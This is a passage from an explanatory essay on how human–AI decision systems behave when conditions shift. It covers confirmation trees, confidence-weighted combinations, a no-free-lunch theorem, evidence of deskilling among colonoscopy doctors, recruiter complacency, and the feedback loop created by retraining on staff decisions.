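When the AI is right half the time, the formula reduces to h, so the tree is only as accurate as one person. With a less accurate AI, the tree does worse than one person. In this example, it scores 76.8% when the AI is right 40% of the time. A shift would rarely push an AI's accuracy below 50% across all cases, but if it did so on one kind of case, the tree would do worse than one person on those cases.

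The tree can also do worse than a very good AI alone. If people are 80% accurate, this happens when the AI is more than about 94% accurate.

If people get worse as well, the tree's accuracy can drop more than that of either the person or the AI. When both go from 80% to 70%, the tree goes from 89.6% to 78.4%, a drop of 11.2 points. Its lead over them shrinks from 9.6 to 8.4 points.

The tree also lets the operator spot a possible drop in accuracy without true labels, by counting how often the person and the AI disagree. In the first example, they disagree on 26% of cases before the AI gets worse and on 44% afterwards. The tie-breakers will also notice the extra work. The count doesn't show whether the person or the AI has got worse, since a similar fall in people's accuracy would also raise it.

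### The tree compared with advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with advice on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The study simulated the tree's decisions, rather than running it live, by pairing people who had worked without the AI in every possible way. A live test would probably give similar results, although a real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed and might take more care over it.

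The tree was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, but in four of them the interval for the difference includes zero. Across all ten, it was about 4.5 points more accurate. It also needed more labour, because the second person had to judge 20% to 49% of the cases.

The tree's lead over advised people came entirely from cases the AI classified correctly, where the tree did 10.4 points better. On cases the AI got wrong, the tree did 11.9 points worse than advised people and 17.2 points worse than people working alone. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses.

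None of the datasets includes a distribution shift, but these figures allow a rough forecast. If a shift made the AI's errors more common but left the differences on cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong unchanged, the tree's lead over advised people would be about 5 points with the AI at 77% accuracy, 1.5 points at 60% and zero at 53%. The tree would therefore lose more accuracy than advised people would, but it would stay ahead until the AI was close to guessing. Its lead over people working alone would disappear at 52%, close to the 50% in the formula.

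In these ten datasets, people advised by an AI coped better with its wrong answers than the nurses did, because they seldom changed their minds. When the AI contradicted them, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. In six of the datasets, people had already judged the same cases without the AI, as the face-matchers had but the nurses had not. Reluctance to change answers gives good protection against a failing AI, but it also loses much of the benefit of a good one.

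The tree depends more on people's own skill. Sixteen further comparisons involved advice with an explanation or other help. The tree did worse in three of these, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Under the formula, the tree would be right only about 70% of the time on such a task. If a shift reduces people to guessing, the tree can't score above 75% even with a perfect AI.

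Since most cases never reach the tie-breaker, Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to the most skilled staff. This also reduces the loss of accuracy when the AI gets worse. With a first person who is right 80% of the time and a tie-breaker who is right 90% of the time, a fall in the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60% lowers the tree's accuracy from 95.4% to 87.6%. This is a drop of 7.8 points, compared with 9.6 points if the tie-breaker is right only 80% of the time.

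### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

In practice, human and AI errors are not independent. In the ten datasets, tie-breakers were right in 71% of the disputes where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If the errors were independent, the two rates would be equal. The cases that an AI gets wrong evidently tend to be hard for people too.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues model dependence between judgements by letting the AI and the second person copy the first person's answer with some probability and otherwise judge independently. They compare the tree with the AI alone and with a majority vote of three people. More copying makes it harder for the tree to beat both. If all the answers are highly correlated, the tree cannot beat both at any level of human and AI accuracy.

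They also calculated the tree's results on six datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfakes and one on rearrest. On all six, the tree beat the three-person vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone. An organisation with one of these AIs would need another reason to use the tree, such as wanting a person to approve every decision or wanting protection in case the AI later fails.

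This protection is most valuable when people and the AI rely on different information. Berger and colleagues cite Choudhary and colleagues' argument that ensembles of people and AI do best when a task needs both digital data and knowledge that only people gain from experience. In five of the six datasets, people's answers resembled each other more than they resembled the AI's.

A shift can remove this protection by misleading the person and the AI in the same way. Suppose the tree screens videos for forgeries, with people right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. A new kind of forgery then makes up 20% of the videos, and people and the AI each recognise only 10% of these. They judge the other videos as well as before. The table compares this shared failure with one in which they lose as much accuracy but err independently. All figures are percentages.

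| | Before | After a shared failure | After independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| AI alone | 90.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Tree | 92.8 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| Cases in dispute | 26 | 24 | 42 |

After the shared failure, the tree's accuracy drops 18 points, more than the person's (14) or the AI's (16). The tree is right about fewer than 3% of the new forgeries, because the first person and the AI usually agree on the wrong answer, and when they disagree, the tie-breaker is usually wrong too. Disputes also become slightly rarer, so an operator who monitored only the number of disputes would get no warning.

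### Weighting answers by confidence

The tree gives the AI one vote whether the AI's stated probability is 51% or 99%. A confidence-weighted combination gives a confident machine more influence. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, multiply two numbers for each category:

- the probability that the person would give the answer they gave if this were the true category, estimated from past cases
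- the machine's probability for the category, after an adjustment to make it calibrated

The combined answer is the category with the largest product. Suppose a radiologist says a scan shows a tumour and is right 80% of the time, both on scans with tumours and on scans without. The machine gives a 70% probability that there is no tumour. The product for "tumour" is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the product for "no tumour" is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the combined answer is "tumour", the same as the radiologist's. If the machine's probability for "no tumour" were 90%, the products would be 0.08 and 0.18, and the combined answer would be "no tumour".

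Multiplying the numbers in this way assumes that the person's and the machine's errors are independent within each category. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues built a model that estimates the correlation instead. They distorted 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears and ovens, with four levels of visual noise. They had 145 people classify the images and rate their confidence as low, medium or high, and ran five image classifiers on the same images.

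At the mildest noise level, the estimated correlation between underlying scores was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. Averaging two equally good scores with correlation ρ leaves (1 + ρ)/2 of the random error variance, which is 70% for a correlation of 0.4 and 85% for 0.7. A person could therefore gain more from a slightly less accurate machine than from a second person. This advantage held only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences, so a shift that hurts the person or the machine much more than the other can end it.

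Kerrigan and colleagues tested their rule on photographs with the same four levels of noise and reported all six measurements. The table gives percentage accuracy with VGG-19, an older image classifier.

| | Mildest noise | Heaviest noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90.0 | 60.2 | 29.8 |
| Machine alone | 88.9 | 77.9 | 11.0 |
| Combination | 94.0 | 80.4 | 13.6 |

The combination's accuracy dropped slightly more than the machine's and much less than the person's, and the combination was the most accurate at both noise levels. But the researchers refitted it at each noise level, using about 5,000 labelled images. A combination still fitted to mild noise would treat the person's answers as about 90% reliable when their reliability had fallen to 60%, and would probably give them too much weight.

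The person's and the machine's answers also became less independent given the true category. A measure of this dependence, which is zero when the answers are independent, rose from 0.12 to 0.31. Part of that rise may reflect the larger number of errors, since a person and a machine that are almost always right have few errors to share.

### An overconfident machine

Kerrigan and colleagues also altered one machine's stated confidence without changing any of its answers. The combination's error rate approached the machine's own as the machine became more overconfident, and approached the person's as it became more underconfident. The combination made fewer errors when the machine's confidence was calibrated than at either extreme. The combination's accuracy can therefore change even if the person and the machine are as accurate as before.

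An outdated calibration can therefore do harm here, as it can under deferral. Suppose the old adjustment turns a certain raw score into a probability of 95%, which used to be correct. After a shift, the machine is right on only 60% of cases with that score, while the person is still right on 80%. The rule still chooses the machine's answer whenever the two disagree on these cases, so the combination's accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, below the person's own. With independent errors, the confirmation tree's accuracy on the same cases would fall only from 94.4% to 83.2%, because the AI has one vote however confident it is.

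Ignoring the machine's confidence makes the combination less accurate when no shift has occurred. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, leaving it out lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 91.1% at the mildest noise level and from 74.8% to 70.1% at the heaviest. Leaving out the person's confidence lowered accuracy by only 0.5 and 1.0 points. The machine's confidence is the most helpful input, but it can also do the most harm after a shift.

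Repairing the calibration may take very little data. In tests by Kerrigan and colleagues, as few as ten labelled cases were enough to fit a combination that beat both the person and the machine. The adjustment has only one number to fit, and the method assumes from the start that the machine is overconfident. The researchers collected those ten cases in an unchanged environment, so an operator would still have to collect new ones after the shift. An operator who learns the outcomes quickly could also update the adjustment after each case.

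### A limit on fixed rules

Even when all parties are perfectly calibrated, a fixed rule for combining their judgements can be less accurate than the least accurate of them. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves this for tasks with two categories, where two or more parties each state a probability that the answer is yes. The rule turns these probabilities into a yes or a no, using no other information and no randomness. Every such rule fails in this way in some settings, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

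"Essentially" allows for two exceptions. The rule may follow another party when that party is completely certain, giving a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. It may also give a preset answer when the party it normally follows gives a probability of exactly 50%.

A small example shows how a shift could turn a good rule into a bad one. A person and a machine judge 15 cases, and each gives every case a probability of either 90% or 40%.

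| Stated probabilities | Cases | True answer is yes, before | True answer is yes, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 90% | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| One 90%, the other 40% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both 40% | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In this example, a human and a machine each assign a 90% probability of yes to ten of 15 cases and 40% to the other five. Both before and after the environment changes, the correct answer is yes in nine of each party's ten 90% cases and two of its five 40% cases, so both parties stay calibrated. Each also classifies 12 of the 15 cases correctly in both periods. The hybrid system averages the two probabilities and answers yes if the result is above 50%. When one party assigns 90% and the other 40%, the average is 65%, so the system answers yes. It classifies 13 cases correctly before the change, one more than either party alone, and 11 afterwards, one fewer than either.

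The hybrid has dropped 13 points, although neither the person nor the machine has dropped at all. Testing either one alone could not have detected the change. Always answering no when the two disagree would only reverse the problem, with 11 right before the change and 13 after.

The theorem doesn't imply that such settings are common, since its proof only constructs one for each rule. The results on noisy photographs show that combinations can beat both the human and the machine in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that depend on the case itself, such as one that sends all chest X-rays to the radiologist.

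Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining predictions succeeds. One is that the parties' predictions are independent, and the other is that the rule has learned from data how the predictions relate to each other and to the true answers. A shift can break the first condition by misleading both parties at once, and the second by making the learned pattern out of date. A rule can also use the exception for certainty, as tennis does when a machine makes line calls. This is safe only while the machine is never wrong when its stated probability is 0% or 100%, which an operator can't assume on unfamiliar cases.

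An operator can check the joint pattern more easily with a combination than with deferral, because the person and the machine both answer every case. In the 15-case example, learning the true answers to the cases on which they disagree would be enough to reveal the reversal. But in the video example, the first person and the AI agreed 82% of the time, and checking only the disagreements would miss most of the new forgeries. The operator therefore also has to check a random sample of the cases on which the person and the machine agree.

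## How long use of AI changes people and training data

In a combination, people judge each case without seeing the AI's answer, but months of working with AI elsewhere may still have changed how well they judge. The best-known evidence for such a change comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often experienced doctors found adenomas in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after their centres introduced it.

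### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Four Polish centres started using the software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues analysed colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before and the three months after the software arrived, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

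The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

| | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so this isn't a drop in accuracy as defined earlier. If 40% of patients had at least one in both periods, the doctors' detection rate among those patients fell from 71% to 56%.

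In the last row, AI seems to have added about 3 points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but the hybrid did about 3 points worse than unaided examinations before the software arrived. Neither difference is statistically significant, but Budzyń and colleagues plausibly warn, based on them, that many trials of detection software may make the AI look better than it is. The doctors in the comparison group also use AI on other days, which may lower their unaided performance.

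That can't be the whole explanation for AI's good results. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. It compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received the software with 97 control facilities, so in this study the comparison group worked in different buildings from the doctors with AI. Detection was higher with AI whatever the doctor's skill.

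### Other explanations for the fall

The Polish study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in detection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that busier doctors may be more tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits.

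The workload objection is weaker than it looks, because the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the count of examinations suggests. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, and the additional ones may have replaced screening examinations. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise in diagnostic examinations mainly to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists.

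But the suspension makes it more likely that the mix of patients changed. People taken from a waiting list may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer adenomas. The later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, but they were also slightly younger. Doctors found adenomas in 15% of patients under 60, compared with 36% of older patients. After adjustment for sex and age group, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. The adjustment accounts for the differences the centres recorded, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

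The fall was also uneven across doctors and centres. Among the five female doctors, the detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 male doctors, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The rate fell most at the two centres where it was initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, did not fall (0.062 per colonoscopy before, 0.063 after), so the extra misses were probably mostly of less dangerous growths.

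van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter published under the study's own title, accept the result but prefer to call it skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

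### Two studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study used a slightly different measure, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
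|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' rate ended 1.1 points lower than it began, with a margin of error of about 4 points. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone undetected. AI had not helped these doctors, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The measure also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it would miss a decline that affected only smaller ones.

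Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the difference in timing may reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using AI. The effect might then be a habit that fades after doctors stop using the software.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients at one centre over three years, during which doctors worked both with and without AI, much as in Poland. The doctors' detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve naturally over three years, which could hide a decline. The Japanese researchers write in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, population and method to settle the matter.

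Routine use may therefore lower unaided detection in some places but not everywhere, and the Polish fall probably overestimates the usual effect. None of these studies covered the case where the AI is present but has become less accurate. In that case, it matters whether the doctors have lost the ability to find adenomas or have merely stopped looking so hard.

### Less attention to a better AI

An experiment with recruiters isolates the second possibility. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. According to Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, and the right answers were known because the data came from an international test of adult skills.

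In one study, some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters with AI beforehand how accurate it was. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* by the HBS AI Institute reports that recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI. They spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically than recruiters with better AI.

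Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people gain less from effort as the AI improves. Suppose a thorough check takes five minutes and always reveals whether the AI is wrong. On average, a recruiter then finds an error every 20 minutes with the 75% AI, every 33 minutes with the 85% AI, and every eight hours or so with the 99% AI. It is quite sensible to stop checking the 99% AI, as long as it stays that accurate.

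The formula for advice on bail predictions shows how this affects robustness. Two teams might both score 85% on a task with two categories. One copies every answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time. The other uses an AI that is right 75% of the time, follows 95% of its right answers and rejects 55% of its wrong ones. If a shift then makes each AI 25 percentage points less accurate and nobody's behaviour changes, the first team falls to 60% and the second to 75%, even though the second team's AI is now no better than a coin toss.

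Dell'Acqua did not change the AI's accuracy during the experiment, so he didn't test this prediction. The recruiters' attention also depended on what he had told them about the AI. In a workplace, people would base their effort on the AI's reputation, which comes from its past performance and would be out of date after a shift. Lost attention should be easier to recover than lost skill, since telling people that the AI has become unreliable might be enough.

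### Skills that people never acquire

*The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the support disappears altogether. Participants solved a series of logic puzzles. One group received predictions from a machine-learning system during the first half and then lost them without warning. A comparison group worked on the same puzzles without any help. Both groups received feedback on their answers throughout, so they could work out the pattern behind the puzzles by trial and error.

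After losing the system, the first group did worse than people who had never had it, and participants who had trusted its predictions most blindly did worst. The experiment used unfamiliar puzzles so that nobody would start with any skill. It therefore concerns learning that never took place, whereas the Polish study concerns doctors who had learned the job decades earlier.

The theory behind the experiment explains how this can happen. People first collect facts and examples about a problem, and by applying them repeatedly they form rules that they can use without much thought. Feedback helps them learn which of their own ideas work. Someone who enters the machine's answer learns whether the machine was right, but little about whether their own answer would have been.

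While the predictions were available, the missing skill had no visible effect. Bauer and colleagues describe a similar case, studied by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which a company's accountants used software that automated fixed-asset records. The accountants' loss of knowledge was noticed only when they lost access to the software. Bauer and colleagues also cite studies that found no deskilling from business software, so the outcome seems to depend on the system's design and how people use it.

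For hybrid classification, the greatest concern is new staff. The screeners in Allegheny County kept their own judgement when the risk scores were wrong, but many of them had learned the job before the tool existed. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors did no worse after the AI was removed than at the beginning. But they had gained about 17 months of experience by then, and their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, had hardly changed. They might have improved more without AI, or they might have reached their plateau before the study began. We can't tell, because there was no comparison group of trainees who never used AI.

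Bauer and colleagues also explain why such losses matter more for machine learning than for older software. When concept drift makes a model unusable, people have to make the decisions until there are enough new cases to retrain it. The quality of the retrained model then depends on the skill of people who have relied on the old model for years.

### Errors that return as labels

Many organisations retrain their models on the decisions of their own staff, because finding out the true answer is too slow or expensive. If staff saw the old model's predictions when they made those decisions, some of its errors will be among the new training labels. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, work out where repeated rounds of this lead. ("Performative" means that the predictions change the data that later models learn from.)

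In their model, an organisation deploys a classifier or other predictor, people make decisions with its help, and the organisation trains the next version to imitate those decisions. For simplicity, they assume that the imitation is perfect. If u is the quality of the current version, measured against the truth, people using it achieve

Δ(u) = u + δ

where δ is what people add or take away. The next version then has quality u + δ, and the cycle starts again. If people improve on the machine at every level of quality, so that δ is never negative, each version is at least as good as the last. If δ is never positive, each version is at best as good as the last. Either way, the process settles at a stable point, where δ is zero and people reproduce the machine's performance.

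Retraining a machine on people's decisions may make a poor machine more accurate and a good one less accurate. The formula for advice with two categories illustrates this, where u is the machine's accuracy. As in the earlier illustration, people follow 90% of the machine's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The table gives the machine's accuracy in percent after successive rounds of retraining on their decisions.

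| | Original | First retraining | Second | Third | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong machine | 85.0 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Weak machine | 65.0 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 75.0 |

The stable point depends only on how people treat the advice. With r and w again standing for the rates at which they follow right and wrong answers, it is

(1 − w) / [(1 − r) + (1 − w)]

Retraining therefore improves the weak machine but gradually makes the strong one less accurate. If people become less attentive and follow 90% of the machine's wrong answers as well as 90% of its right ones, the stable point falls from 75% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Loss of attention and contamination of the data thus make each other worse.

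An organisation that doesn't know the correct answers can't tell whether its performance is improving or declining. It might monitor the machine by counting how often staff agree with it, but the staff have seen the machine's answers, which can influence their own. In this example, they agree with the strong machine 87% of the time and with the weak one 83%. A shift that cut the machine's accuracy by 20 percentage points would lower the agreement rate by only 4.

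Real models don't imitate people perfectly, which can help or harm. If people's mistakes are scattered at random, a model trained on many of their decisions will average out most of the mistakes and make fewer than they do. Mistakes that people adopt from the old model cluster in the same kinds of case, so averaging can make them more frequent. Suppose a new insult appears on a forum, the old model rates posts containing it as harmless, and moderators who see this rating accept it 70% of the time. A new model that learns the most common label for such posts will then pass all of them. If the moderators had not seen the rating and had wrongly passed only 20% of the posts, the new model would have learned to flag all of them.

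### An experiment with knapsacks

To estimate how people respond to machines of different quality, Sühr and colleagues had 1,408 participants each solve ten knapsack problems. In a knapsack problem, the solver is given items with different values and weights and tries to pack the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Computers can find the best answer, so the researchers could score every solution as a percentage of the best possible value.

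People helped by a poor model did worse than people who had no help, though they generally improved on its suggestions. From the participants' responses, Sühr and colleagues conclude that an organisation starting with any model between 72% and 92% would end up at about 92% after repeated retraining. Paying people more for better solutions made no difference. The final level would have been higher if participants had always submitted the better of their own solution and the model's, which they could easily identify by comparing the total values.

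This is encouraging for optimisation but isn't evidence about classification. A participant can see which of two packed knapsacks is worth more, but a radiologist who disagrees with an AI about a shadow on a scan has no similar way to check who is right. Classification also gives no partial credit for a wrong category. People are therefore less likely to improve reliably on a classifier. The true answers also stayed the same throughout the experiment, so it doesn't show how quickly people and a retrained machine would recover from a shift.

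Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts verify the decisions used for training, following up patients to confirm their diagnoses, or at least training only on cases where the label is probably correct. The last option is the cheapest, but it is weaker under distribution shift because the cases with the most certain labels will tend to be familiar.

### When whole organisations learn from machines

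Mutual learning can also work well. Sturm (2023), in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, describes a group of traders who worked alongside a machine-learning system that also traded. The people and the system learned from each other, and together they outperformed either one alone. Unlike in most of the cases above, traders soon find out whether a decision made money, so they can't mistake a shared error for a success for long.

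Sturm also ran agent-based simulations, in which many people and machine-learning systems interact across an organisation. The machines could take over some of the search for unorthodox ideas from the people. Aligning human and machine learning mostly helped the organisation, but harmed it under certain conditions. Sturm concludes that managers must consider the environment when coordinating the two.

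Alignment could erode the independence on which a confirmation tree relies. Staff who learn the job from an AI's answers will come to share some of its blind spots, and an AI retrained on their decisions will pick up theirs. Hiding the AI's answer on each case doesn't prevent this. After some years, staff and the AI could still judge each case separately, but their judgements would no longer be independent, and they would be more likely to make the same mistake on a new kind of case.

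### Why stable conditions hide the change

As long as the machine is accurate, a decline in its users' judgment barely affects the results and may even seem to improve them. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time. When a hospital first adopts it, staff follow 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. A few years later, they follow 98% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The table uses the formula for two categories to show the hybrid's accuracy, in percent, if a shift then lowers the machine's accuracy to 70%.

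| | Before the shift | After the shift | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff as they were at adoption | 92.8 | 81.5 | 11.3 |
| Staff a few years later | 93.6 | 71.6 | 22.0 |

Before the shift, the less vigilant staff do slightly better, because they reject fewer right answers and there are few wrong ones to catch. Yearly figures would therefore show a small improvement. But their accuracy now falls almost twice as far after the shift, close to the machine's drop of 25 points. This loss of vigilance develops more slowly than the tiredness that lowers an expert's accuracy within a session, and rest would not reverse it.

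A hospital that tests its staff without AI only when it adopts the system may later overestimate how well they can work alone. If they scored 80% in that test, the hospital may assume that they would still score 80% if the AI failed and had to be switched off. In the Polish data, a centre that used the earlier detection rate to plan for a software outage would have expected to find adenomas in 28% of patients but would have found them in 22%. The overestimate is likely to be larger where the original staff have been replaced by people who never practised without AI.

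The reverse error is also possible. If an organisation tests its staff without AI for the first time after years of AI use, it will learn what protection it has now, but it may overestimate the AI's benefit if their skills have declined. To separate the benefit from the decline, it also needs a measurement from before the staff began using AI.

van de Sande and colleagues propose auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and scheduling regular periods in which staff work with the AI switched off. Such periods would also provide practice and a supply of labels that the current model hasn't influenced. For rare or subtle findings, however, the audit is slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and as many after it. The Polish centres each contributed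 about 200 to the study in the three months before AI, so one centre alone would need about a year for each measurement. If the AI really does help, the patients examined in that time would bear the cost. Stored cases with known diagnoses are a cheaper alternative for reading scans, since nobody's care depends on the answers, though staff who know they are being tested may look harder than they do on an ordinary day.
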